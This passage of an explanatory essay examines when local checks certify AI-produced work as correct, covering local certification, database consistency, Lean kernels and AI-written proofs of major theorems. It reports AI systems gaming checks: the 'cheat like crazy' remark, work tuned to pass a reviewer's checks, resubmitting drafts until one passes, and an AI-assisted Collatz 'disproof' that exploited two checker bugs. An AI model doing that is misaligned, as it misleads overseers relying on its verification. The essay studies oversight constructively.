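# When local checks suffice to certify that AI-produced work is correct as a whole

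## Local checks and global correctness

AI systems now produce proofs, programs, analyses and reports that are too long for the people who asked for them to read in full. Instead, those people read a few pages, rerun a calculation or test one function of a program, and if each piece looks right, they have to decide whether to rely on the whole. Mathematicians and computer scientists have long studied when correct parts guarantee a correct whole. They have proved that the guarantee holds for some kinds of work, but ordinary engineering, research and writing usually lack it.

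In an extreme case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He said the printed proof would be far too long for any human to check, Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

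That confidence rested on programs that checked every inference. Someone who receives a 300-page market analysis from an AI system has no such program. She can read ten pages closely, and they will probably read well, but good writing is weaker evidence of correctness than it used to be. Terence Tao told Live Science for *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal".

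### The basic terms

A *local check* tests a small, bounded part of a piece of work, such as one step of an argument, the sum of one row in a table, or the interface between two components. A *global property* belongs to the work as a whole, such as whether an argument's conclusion is true or whether a system never deadlocks, meaning that its parts never end up all waiting for one another.

Sometimes local checks alone can establish a global property. *What can be certified compactly?* (2022) gives the example of a network in which every node counts its own neighbours. If no node finds more than three, then no node in the network has more than three, and this is established without any node examining the whole network. Most properties of interest are harder to check. To find out whether a network contains a loop, a node might have to look arbitrarily far.

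A *certificate*, or witness, is extra information that comes with a result and makes its correctness easier to check. Someone who claims that 8,051 is not prime can attach the factors 83 and 97, so the reader does one multiplication instead of a search. The *prover* supplies the certificate and the *verifier* checks it. Feuilloley (2019), in *Introduction to local certification*, describes the same device in networks, where most properties cannot be checked purely locally but labels on the nodes make local checking possible.

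A checking method is *sound* if it does not accept wrong work, or accepts it only with a stated small probability. The factor check is sound because no two whole numbers greater than one multiply to a prime, so the check never accepts a prime as composite. A method is *complete* if it accepts all correct work that is suitably presented. The factor check is complete because every composite number has two such factors. A method can easily have one property without the other. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless, because it also rejects correct work.

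A *specification* is the exact statement of what a proof should establish or what a program should do. For a program that sorts names, it could be "The output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order." If the specification required only alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a check to mean what people take it to mean. When someone checks the factors of 8,051 with a calculator, the trusted base includes the calculator and the person who typed in the digits.

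### A coloured map and an impossible staircase

Suppose someone colours each country on a map with one of three colours, and countries that share a border must have different colours. A checker can take each border in turn and compare only the two colours that meet there. If every border passes, the whole colouring is correct, because the global property consists only of the conditions on the borders.

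The colouring can also support a claim about the blank map, namely that three colours are enough for it. Looking at a small part of a large blank map does not usually settle that claim. The colouring serves as the certificate, an example that *Decreasing verification radius in local certification* (2024) uses, and it is small because each country carries only the name of its own colour. If three colours are enough, a prover can supply a colouring that passes at every border. If they are not, every colouring fails at one border or more. For example, Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another, so with only three colours two of them must match, and the check fails at the border between those two. *Complexity landscape for local certification* (2025) puts the general requirement in the same form, that some assignment of certificates passes at every node if the property is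 true, and every assignment fails at one node or more if it is false.

The impossible staircase has four flights that run round a square and meet at right angles. A person who walks round it in one direction climbs all the way and arrives back where she started. Oscar Reutersvärd drew it in 1937, and Lionel Penrose and his son Roger later discovered it independently and made it famous. A carpenter could build any one corner of it. *Impossible by Degrees* (2026) counts the staircase among the archetypal impossible objects, figures that are coherent in each part but have no consistent three-dimensional interpretation.

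Let the four flights of the staircase rise by *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and *d*₄, all greater than zero. A full circuit then raises the walker by *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄, which is more than zero. But a circuit that ends where it began must raise her by exactly zero, so the staircase cannot be built. An inspector who looks at each corner confirms that each rise is positive but never checks the sum. No single corner is at fault, because the carpenter could leave out any one flight and build the other three.

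A certificate helps here too. The person who drew the staircase writes a height at each corner, and the inspector checks that each flight's top number is larger than its bottom number. The heights would have to satisfy *h*₁ < *h*₂ < *h*₃ < *h*₄ < *h*₁, which is impossible, so at least one flight fails whatever the artist writes. The inspector still looks at one flight at a time, but two flights that meet at a corner must now share a single height there, which the earlier check did not require.

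An argument can be circular in the same way as the staircase. In a long report, one result may rest on a second, the second on a third, and the third on the first. Each inference is valid given the result it cites, but together they establish none of the three results. Numbering the results and letting each cite only lower-numbered ones exposes the circle, for the same reason that the heights expose the staircase.

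### Valid steps, a valid conclusion and a true answer

People who say that a piece of work "checks out" tend to conflate three claims: that every step is valid, that the conclusion follows from the premises, and that the conclusion is true and answers what the user asked.

Suppose a clinic asks an AI system to report how many doses of a vaccine to order for the winter. The report finds in the census that 4,000 people over 65 live in the district, and in the clinic's records that 70% of its registered patients over 65 had the vaccine last year. It multiplies the two figures and recommends 2,800 doses. A reviewer who checks each step separately finds that both figures match their sources and the multiplication is right. But the conclusion doesn't follow unless the district's residents and the clinic's patients are the same people. The report's reliance on this is an *interface assumption*,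 something that one part of a piece of work takes for granted about the parts it connects to.

Now suppose the district has only one clinic, everyone is registered there, and last year's rate will hold. With those premises added, the conclusion follows. It may still be false, because the census is ten years old. Even if it is true, it may not be what the clinic needed, because the clinic also vaccinates younger patients with asthma and wanted a figure that included them.

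One could fairly object that the multiplication was never a valid step, since it combined figures about two different groups. Whether a local check catches this error depends on what counts as checking a step. In a formal proof, the rules of inference also govern how steps connect. Each step must use earlier lines exactly as they were stated, so if every step is valid, the conclusion follows. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check formal proofs mechanically, depend on this. In ordinary prose, someone reading a single step sees the numbers but may have no reason to ask which group each number describes.

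A formal proof does not guarantee that the statement it proves is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The code omits the condition that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would accept no proof of it. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore gave separate grounds for saying that the statement was correct, that the code proved that statement, and that the proof was valid.

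Mathematical proofs are easier to certify than reports about the world in one respect, because they start from axioms. A report about the world takes its premises from measurements, such as a census, and from what other people say. Checking only the reasoning can miss a false premise.

### Checking every part and checking a sample

Local checks guarantee that the coloured map is correct only if they cover every border. With the four countries and three colours, the best colouring leaves one bad border out of six, and a checker who looks at one border at random will miss it five times in six.

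The odds of catching an error by spot checks are much worse on a large piece of work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks inferences, checked all 175,187 modules, or files of code, in the proof and rejected none. If one module had contained a fatal error and people had instead checked 1,000 modules picked at random, they would have had about a 99.4% chance of missing it.

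A checker can use a random sample to estimate how common errors are. If 1% of the modules were bad, a random sample of 300 would contain no bad modules only about one time in twenty, so a clean sample of that size is decent evidence that the rate is lower than 1%. But 1% of 175,187 modules is about 1,750, and one bad module may be enough to invalidate a proof. A 1% error rate might be tolerable in a directory of addresses, since a wrong entry misleads only the people who look it up. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to check work in which an error doesn't affect the other parts, but a poor way to check work in which a single error can invalidate the conclusion. A probabilistically checkable proof avoids this problem by using a special encoding, which lets a checker expose a false claim with high probability by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Ordinary documents lack this encoding,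 so checking random pages doesn't provide the same assurance.

### Honest mistakes and work made to pass

All of these odds assume that the location of errors doesn't depend on what the checker examines. This is roughly true of a tired clerk's slips. But when somebody has tuned work to pass a check, the remaining errors tend to be in the parts the check doesn't cover. If a reviewer always reads the summary and the first chapter, those will be good. Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

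Repeated attempts can get wrong work accepted even without any cheating. Suppose that nine in ten of a system's drafts are wrong, that a check catches 99% of the wrong ones and passes all the right ones, and that the system submits fresh drafts until one passes. Out of every 1,000 drafts, 100 right ones and 9 wrong ones pass, so about 8% of the accepted work is wrong, although the check misses only 1% of wrong drafts. If the task is beyond the system and every draft is wrong, all of the accepted work is wrong, and it takes about a hundred attempts on average to get a draft accepted.

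The strict kind of soundness removes this problem for the claim under test. *Optimal local certification on graphs of bounded pathwidth* (2025) defines it so that the verifier rejects a false claim whatever labels the prover supplies. A prover with a bad map can try a million colourings, and a check of every border will reject them all. The specification and the trusted base remain open to attack. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, as Xena notes. A Lean check of AI-written code still seems useful where the checkers take precautions, though some people conclude from the bug that it is worth little. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the checkers ran several independently written programs on an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. A person who approves paragraphs by eye has no comparable protection, and nobody has proved that her judgement is sound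 in the strict sense.

### Approving AI work one task at a time

This bears on a proposal for supervising AI systems. In *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought describes an AI adviser on business decisions that imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, instead of being trained on whatever later made money. More generally, Ought favours building systems from tasks that people can understand and supervising the reasoning steps directly. *Thoughts on process based supervision* follows the idea from Ought to the writer Holden Karnofsky, who credits it mainly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and notes a newer name for it, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. The optimization is "myopic" because training rewards the system only for the current step, while the supervisor looks ahead to judge whether that step is good.

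Supervising a system's steps rather than its final results has real attractions. Ought argues that systems trained on results may learn to game the measure of those results, and that long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research often have no results to train on. But on those tasks, users also cannot rely on the outcome to reveal errors the supervisor missed. For a forecast about 2060, the approved steps are nearly all the evidence anyone will have for decades.

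Each approval is a local check. A supervisor who approves every task has approved the whole if the tasks fit together like the borders of the map, but if they fit together like the flights of the staircase, she can be right every time and still end up with a plan that cannot work. Supervisors therefore need to know which kinds of AI output are like the map, and whether they can have the rest delivered with information that makes local checks sufficient, as the heights at the corners do for the staircase.

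## Which properties can be certified by local checks

A ledger shows when local checks establish a global property. Each line holds an entry and a running balance, and an auditor checks line by line that the new balance equals the previous balance plus the entry. If the opening balance is right and every line passes, the closing balance is right for the entries listed. This follows by induction, because if the balance before a passing line is correct, so is the balance after it. Formal proofs rely on the same kind of induction over their steps. The coloured map is simpler, because its global property is just that all the local properties hold.

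The auditor has to check every line, since one skipped line can make the closing balance wrong by any amount. Each page must also open with the balance that closed the previous page. If page 8 opens with a different balance from the one that closed page 7, the total can be wrong even when each page is correct on its own. Finally, each check has to be sound, meaning that it passes only correct lines. If the auditor lets through discrepancies of up to a penny, the errors can add up to £100 over 10,000 lines.

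The pages of a ledger form a chain, so comparing each page with the next is enough to show that they all fit together. When parts form a ring, every pair can agree even though the whole set does not fit together.

### Three constraints that cannot all hold

Let *x*, *y* and *z* each be 0 or 1, and require that *x* ≠ *y*, *y* ≠ *z* and *z* ≠ *x*. Any two of these constraints can be satisfied together. For example, *x* = 0, *y* = 1, *z* = 0 satisfies the first two. But all three can't be satisfied at once, because with only two possible values, *x* ≠ *y* and *y* ≠ *z* force *x* = *z*, which contradicts *z* ≠ *x*.

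A parity argument gives the same result. Two unequal bits add up to 1, so the three constraints would require (*x* + *y*) + (*y* + *z*) + (*z* + *x*) = 3, but the left side equals 2(*x* + *y* + *z*), which is even. The argument extends to longer rings, such as one of 101 bits in which each must differ from the next. Dropping any one constraint from that ring lets the other 100 hold together, so a reviewer who examines larger and larger groups of constraints finds no conflict until she examines all 101. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, trace this device to Tseitin, who in 1968 built arbitrarily large sets of logical conditions that cannot all hold together, although any fixed number of them can.

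The same conflict can arise in data. Suppose a company has two offices, North and South, and logs which one each of three employees worked in each day. An AI-written report summarises the log in three tables, one for each pair of employees, listing the combinations of offices that occurred for that pair.

| Ann, Bob | Bob, Cara | Ann, Cara |
|---|---|---|
| North, South | North, South | North, South |
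| South, North | South, North | South, North |

A reviewer compares the tables two at a time. A log in which Ann and Cara always work together, and Bob always works in the other office, would produce both the Ann–Bob table and the Bob–Cara table. The other pairs of tables are compatible in the same way. Yet no log could have produced all three, because the company has only two offices and the three people would have had to be in three different offices each day.

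Database researchers call tables *pairwise consistent* if every two of them could have come from a common source, and *globally consistent* if all of them could have come from a single source.

### When agreement in pairs is enough

*On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis, 1983) shows that pairwise consistency guarantees global consistency exactly when the pattern of overlaps between the tables is *acyclic*. This pattern depends only on which columns each table has. If it is cyclic, some data will make every pair of tables agree even though the tables have no common source.

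An overlap pattern is acyclic if the tables can be arranged in a tree, a diagram without loops, so that the tables containing each column form a connected part of the tree. Tables with columns AB, BC and CD can be arranged this way by placing them in a line in that order. Tables with columns AB, BC and AC cannot, because whichever table goes in the middle, the column it lacks appears in the tables at both ends.

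Atserias and Kolaitis also describe a mechanical test, Graham's algorithm, that gives the same answer. It repeatedly deletes any column that appears in only one table and any table whose columns all appear in another table. The pattern is acyclic if no tables are left. With AB, BC and CD, the algorithm deletes column A, then deletes the remaining table B because BC contains it, and continues until no tables are left. With AB, BC and AC, every column appears in two tables and no table contains another, so there is nothing to delete.

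Atserias and Kolaitis prove that an acyclic pattern is enough by building the common source one table at a time. Because the pattern is acyclic, the tables can be ordered so that all the columns a new table shares with the merged data lie within a single earlier table. The pairwise check has already compared those two tables, so the new table fits the merged data and can be added to it.

In a ring, the last table shares columns with two earlier tables, and no single earlier table contains all the shared columns. When the Ann–Bob and Bob–Cara tables are merged, Ann and Cara are always in the same office, but the Ann–Cara table always has them in different offices. The pairwise checks miss this contradiction because they compare Ann's entries in one pair of tables and Cara's in another, without ever comparing the combinations of the two.

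A cyclic pattern removes the guarantee, but the tables can still have a common source. If all three had listed only "North, North" and "South, South", for example, they could have come from a log in which everybody works together. A common source can also be false, since an AI system could invent a log and derive three consistent tables from it.

Published statistics usually include counts. For example, a report might count people by age and region in one table, by region and income in another, and by age and income in a third. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) prove in *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* that the acyclicity theorem also holds for tables with counts. But they show that, for any fixed cyclic pattern, deciding whether such tables have a common source is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For tables without counts, a fast method exists for each fixed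 pattern. A reader of the three statistical tables may therefore be unable to tell whether any population could have produced them, although someone who holds the underlying records can settle the question by supplying them.

Supplying the records amounts to adding a table, which can make a cyclic pattern acyclic. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025) gives an acyclic example of four tables, with columns ABC, ACE, CDE and EFA. Without ACE, the other three form a ring in which each pair shares one column (A, C or E). With ACE included, checking the tables in pairs is enough. ACE works as a certificate because if the other three tables conflict, no version of ACE agrees with all of them. But tables with many columns can be very large. With ten possible values in each column, a two-column table has at most 100 different rows, while a six-column table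 can have a million.

### Labels on a network

Computer scientists have studied certificate size in detail for networks. Korman, Kutten and Peleg, in *Proof labeling schemes*, asked how large the labels must be to verify a global property locally, when a prover labels each node and each node sees only its own surroundings. Göös and Suomela (2011), in *Locally Checkable Proofs*, let nodes look up to some fixed distance and sorted properties by how many bits each label needs. As with the colours on the map, the labels pass only if every node accepts them. According to Feuilloley, the idea grew out of fault-tolerant computing, where each computer in a network rechecks its neighbours from time to time and a single alarm is enough to start a repair.

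A network is two-colourable if one can give each node one of two colours so that linked nodes always differ. This is the puzzle about *x*, *y* and *z* again, with nodes for variables. A ring of 1,000 nodes is two-colourable and a ring of 1,001 is not, yet a node in either ring sees only a short stretch of ring on each side, so the nodes cannot tell which kind of ring they are in. One bit per node solves this:

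1. The prover writes a colour, 0 or 1, on each node's label.
2. Each node checks that all its neighbours have the other colour.

On the ring of 1,001, any choice of bits leaves two neighbours with the same colour, and both reject.

A *spanning tree* is a set of links that connects every node of a connected network without forming a loop. A council that can afford to clear only a few roads of snow might choose one, so that every village stays reachable and no cleared road is redundant. Whether a given set of links is a spanning tree depends on the whole network, but a label with two entries makes it checkable. The prover picks one node as the root and writes on every label the root's identity and that node's distance from the root along the tree. Each node then makes these checks:

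- All its neighbours in the network name the same root as it does.
- If its distance is 0, its own identity is the root's, and all its neighbours along the chosen links have distance 1.
- If its distance is greater than 0, exactly one neighbour along the chosen links has a distance one smaller, and all the others have a distance one larger.

If the chosen links contain a loop, a node with the largest stated distance on the loop has two neighbours there whose distances are no larger than its own. The checks allow at most one such neighbour, so the node rejects. If there is no loop but the links leave the network in two pieces, a node with the smallest distance in each piece has no neighbour with a smaller distance, so it can pass only if its distance is 0 and it is the root. If all nodes name the same root, only one piece can contain it, so a node in the other piece rejects.

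The distances serve the same purpose as the heights on the impossible staircase. Programmers use a similar certificate to rule out deadlock when they number a program's locks and have the program acquire them only in rising order.

The labels grow with the logarithm of the number of nodes, *n*, so in a network of a million nodes the root's identity and the distance take about 20 bits each. Göös and Suomela prove that much shorter labels cannot work, and their argument is easiest to follow for the claim that a ring contains exactly one leader. If labels much shorter than log *n* bits were enough, then in a large collection of correctly labelled rings with one leader each, some rings would have identical labels around the places where one would cut them. Two of these rings could be cut open there and joined into a single ring twice as long. Every node in the long ring would still have surroundings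 that occur in some correct ring, so every node would accept, even though the ring has two leaders. In much the same way, a report stitched together from passages of sound reports could get past a reviewer who checks each passage separately.

### Claims that rule something out

Some claims that a solution is the best possible have very short certificates. These claims seem harder to certify than a colouring or a tree, which a prover can exhibit, because they concern all the alternatives. Suppose an AI system assigns volunteers to shifts, one shift each, and claims that no other plan fills more shifts. Göös and Suomela describe a certificate that takes one bit per node. The prover marks either the volunteer or the shift in each assigned pair, so that every possible pair, whether or not the plan uses it, has a marked member. Any plan needs a different marked member for each of its pairs, so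 no plan can have more pairs than there are marks, and the proposed plan has exactly that many. A theorem of König guarantees that such a marking exists whenever the plan is the best possible.

Short labels can also prove that something does not exist. To prove that no route leads from one place to another through a network of one-way streets, the prover marks a set of nodes that contains the start but not the destination and has no street leading out of it. This again takes one bit per node. Göös and Suomela left open whether labels of a fixed size can always prove that a route exists.

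Other claims need far longer labels. Göös and Suomela give the following sizes for connected networks.

| Claim | Bits per node | What the label can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours are enough | 1 | The node's colour |
| Two colours are not enough | Order log *n* | A spanning tree rooted on an odd ring, and a count around that ring |
| Three colours are enough | 2 | The node's colour |
| Three colours are not enough | At least order *n*²/log *n*, at most order *n*² | A map of the whole network |
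| The network is symmetric | Order *n*² | A map of the whole network |

A network is symmetric if one can rearrange its nodes, moving at least one, and leave the pattern of links unchanged. Certifying symmetry with local checks requires long labels. Suppose two copies of a network with no symmetry are joined by a long path. The result is symmetric because the copies can trade places, but it would not be if the two ends were different networks without symmetry. The check at a node in the middle of the path covers only the path, so the labels there have to identify what is at the ends. There are so many networks of *k* nodes without symmetry that identifying one takes on the order of *k*² bits. If the labels were much shorter, two different networks would lead to the same labels in the middle. One could then join half of one example to half of the other, and every local check would pass on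 a network that is not symmetric.

Labels of order *n*² bits are enough to certify any property of a connected *n*-node network that a computer can decide from its pattern of links. The prover gives every node a complete map of the network. Each node checks that its neighbours hold the same map and that the map matches the node's own surroundings, then works out the answer from the map. For 1,000 nodes, each copy of the map takes about half a million bits. Every node also does the whole calculation, so local checking no longer saves any work.

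*Local certification of local properties* (2023) calls this result one of the field's fundamental ones and notes that it depends on the nodes having unique identifiers. Without them, twelve nodes in a ring could all hold a map of a ring of six, and each node's surroundings would match the map.

Local checks cannot certify that a network is connected, even if each node's label contains a full map of the network. If the network is in two pieces, the labels in each piece can describe that piece as the whole, and every check will pass because no node has a neighbor in the other piece. For the same reason, a reader who checks every chapter she received cannot conclude that none is missing unless she has a trusted list of the chapters.

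### What a certificate costs

The nodes in a ring cannot determine by local checks alone whether the ring is two-colourable, but they can verify that it is if each is given one extra bit. Whether a property is locally checkable therefore depends on the certificate that comes with it. The certificate's length matters, but so does the work of finding it. Definitions of local certification usually give the prover unlimited computing power, as Feuilloley points out, but a real prover's computing power is limited. For example, a three-colouring of a network is easy to check edge by edge, but no known method quickly finds one for every network that has one.

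The checkers may also need too much computing power. *Polynomial-Time Space-Optimal Silent Self-Stabilizing Minimum-Degree Spanning Tree Construction* (2014) considers spanning trees whose busiest node has at most one more link than the busiest node in the best possible tree. It proves that if each node is limited to polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size), no labelling scheme can certify this property unless NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The complete map can certify it only because each node may compute for as long as it needs.

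The label size needed also depends on the rules of the check. *A hierarchy of local decision* (2016) studies checks in which a prover and a disprover, who tries to refute the claim, take turns labelling the nodes. With three turns, labels of order log *n* bits are enough to establish that a network is symmetric, while a prover alone needs order *n*² bits. Some properties cannot be certified with short labels in any fixed number of turns.

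Korman and colleagues found that verifying a result locally can take more bits of communication than computing it. In the journal version, *Proof labeling schemes* (2010), they observe that verification can take fewer resources when an algorithm computes a result and verifies it at the same time. Someone who wants to check an AI system's work piece by piece may therefore do better to ask for the certificate together with the work than to construct one afterwards.

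## Formal proofs checked step by step

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical claim. Each line is a statement in an exact formal language, and a program can check it against the earlier lines without interpreting the statements. Leonardo de Moura started Lean, the language of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, at Microsoft Research in 2013 (Broekhoff, 2025). An AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from August 2026 also uses Lean.

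In a proof assistant such as Lean, the formal language defines what counts as a statement, and the inference rules determine which statements follow from others. The kernel checks every step against those rules. The rest of the system helps people and AI systems find proofs, and ordinary mistakes in it do not let a false theorem through. Lean users rarely write out every step. Instead, they call *tactics*, programs that search for proofs of small claims and pass the results to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a bug in a tactic named grind, which could treat two forms of the same value as different values. In one case, this led grind to produce an invalid proof, which the kernel rejected. An AI system that writes Lean can guess at proofs, as a tactic does, because the kernel checks them and a bad guess only wastes time.

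### Four lines in the kernel

Here is a proof that 2 divides 12. The first two lines are theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

1. For every whole number *n*, if 4 divides *n*, then 2 divides *n*.
2. 4 divides 12.
3. If 4 divides 12, then 2 divides 12. (From line 1, with 12 for *n*.)
4. 2 divides 12. (From lines 3 and 2.)

To check line 3, the kernel removes "for every whole number *n*" from line 1, replaces each remaining *n* with 12, and compares the result with line 3. Line 4 uses the rule *modus ponens*, which allows the step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". Without doing any division, the kernel checks that line 3 has the form "if A, then B", that its A is the same as line 2, and that its B is the same as line 4. If line 2 had been "3 divides 12", the kernel would have rejected line 4, because that statement, though true, is not the condition in line 3.

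Lean stores the proof more compactly. If *h* is the proof of line 1 and *k* the proof of line 2, the whole proof is the expression *h* 12 *k*. The kernel infers that *h* 12 proves line 3, checks that *k* proves the condition in line 3, and infers that *h* 12 *k* proves line 4. Lean treats statements as types and proofs as values of those types, so people also call its kernel a type checker.

The kernel accepts two statements as a match if they are identical or become identical after a calculation. For example, "2 + 2 divides 12" matches "4 divides 12". This makes proofs much shorter, but it makes the kernel more complicated than a program that only compares strings of symbols.

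### Why checking each step is enough

Suppose all the axioms are true, and each inference rule gives only true statements when applied to true statements. Then every line of an accepted proof is true, including the last. If some line were false, there would be a first false line. It couldn't be an axiom, so it would have to follow by a rule from earlier lines, which would all be true. The rule would then have led from true statements to a false one, which contradicts the supposition. For proofs that use temporary assumptions, "true" means "true whenever the assumptions are".

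The same induction worked for the ledger, and it holds for a proof of any length. A valid inference rule allows no small errors that could add up, so the last line of a 17-million-line proof is as secure as the last line of a four-line proof.

The argument needs every step to pass a sound check, because a single false line in a formal system can make it possible to prove anything. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by any number shows that the number equals 0, so all numbers are equal. In Lean, the standard statement False should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it. Someone could therefore use a bug that lets through a proof of False to fake a proof of any theorem.

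### What remains to be trusted

A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces complete proofs that a small independent program can check. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began building the proof-checking system Automath in the late 1960s. Users of such a proof assistant don't need to trust the tactics, the editor or the AI system, and anyone who distrusts the official kernel can write another. Chris Bailey wrote one for Lean, called nanoda, in the programming language Rust.

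The trusted base is small compared with the proofs, but it is not empty:

- **The logic and its axioms.** Lean has three standard axioms. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, one lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and one lets a proof treat related objects as a single object, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes the three as known to be consistent. Logicians show this by building a model of the logic inside set theory, so they take set theory for granted.
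- **The kernel as a program.** The induction is about the rules, and the code may fail to apply them.
- **Whatever the kernel runs on.** This includes the compiler, the machine and libraries that the kernel calls. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions can make Lean produce unsound results.
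- **The statement.** Someone still has to judge whether it is the intended one.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in three days of lectures. Several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair the gap, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published a 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic recounts this history in its September 2026 announcement that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

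According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. The proof follows the argument of Wiles and Taylor, so the mathematics was not new. It contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics or Lean they wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents also built on earlier human work, using Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, and adapting 106 files from two other projects.

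The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, which DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each node, or "card", holds one statement and, later, its proof. An agent proving a card can use the statements of its children, the cards directly beneath it, before they have been proved. One agent could therefore show that a theorem follows from two lemmas while others worked on the lemmas. They only had to agree on the exact wording of the lemmas. An agent proved the last outstanding statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August. The rest of the tree was complete within seconds, because every remaining card had already been proved on the assumption that its children were true.

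Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had begun a proof. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted effort, but the error would not have made the final theorem wrong. Although a parent card can be validly proved from a false child, the false child can't be proved, so that branch of the tree would have stayed open.

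Prove2Me compiled each card separately, against only the statements of its children, so its "Proved" mark was not yet a guarantee. In principle, two cards could both pass with proofs that relied on each other. That evening, one of the agents told the project's readers that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The acceptance test it described included a check that the dependency graph had no loops and ended in the axioms.

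The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. The day after, it built the whole tree as a single Lean project. The build fails unless the final theorem rests on exactly the three standard axioms, with no use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The team also ran two outside checkers. Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, confirmed that the proved statement matched a reference file and replayed the whole proof through the kernel. Nanoda, with small patches for speed, also accepted every declaration.

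### Lines that nobody has read

According to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics. This does not weaken the case for the final theorem, because the soundness induction requires that each step pass a check, and the kernel has checked them all. Human readers would add almost nothing to that case, however many lines they read.

A wrong intermediate definition would not change what the final theorem says, because Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. If an agent had wrongly defined some piece of advanced geometry in a file that nobody opened, the theorems about it would be about something other than what was intended. But one could write out the definition in full everywhere the proof uses it, and the proof would still end in the same statement about whole numbers. The team's build also derives Mathlib's own version of the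 theorem from the agents' version.

The unread lines matter to anyone who wants to use more than the final theorem. The agents proved several famous results only in the special cases that the argument needed, and the documentation warns against citing any of them as the general theorem. The files are also poorly suited to reuse by other mathematicians. Roughly two in five of their theorem statements are exact duplicates of another, and a clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

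### A false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. The proof was wrong, but it contained no placeholders, and both Lean's official kernel and a copy of the nanoda checker accepted it.

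The bug was in how the kernel handled certain definitions of new data types. When one type contains another, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that some arguments dropped out of this auxiliary definition, so the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression in one of these arguments could lead to a proof of False. Lean's normal front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's language, would have caught the expression, but a program can send definitions to the kernel directly. The logic itself was sound, but the induction failed because it relied on the false premise that the kernel had checked every step.

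Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel skipped, but the copy that passed the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It didn't compare names in another kind of expression. The disproof took an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and put it where the official kernel didn't check. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the report on the kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

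Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the bug also worked against Comparator. The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. That conclusion is fair, but the case also shows that a single proof can exploit two bugs at once.

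Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

### More routes to a false proof

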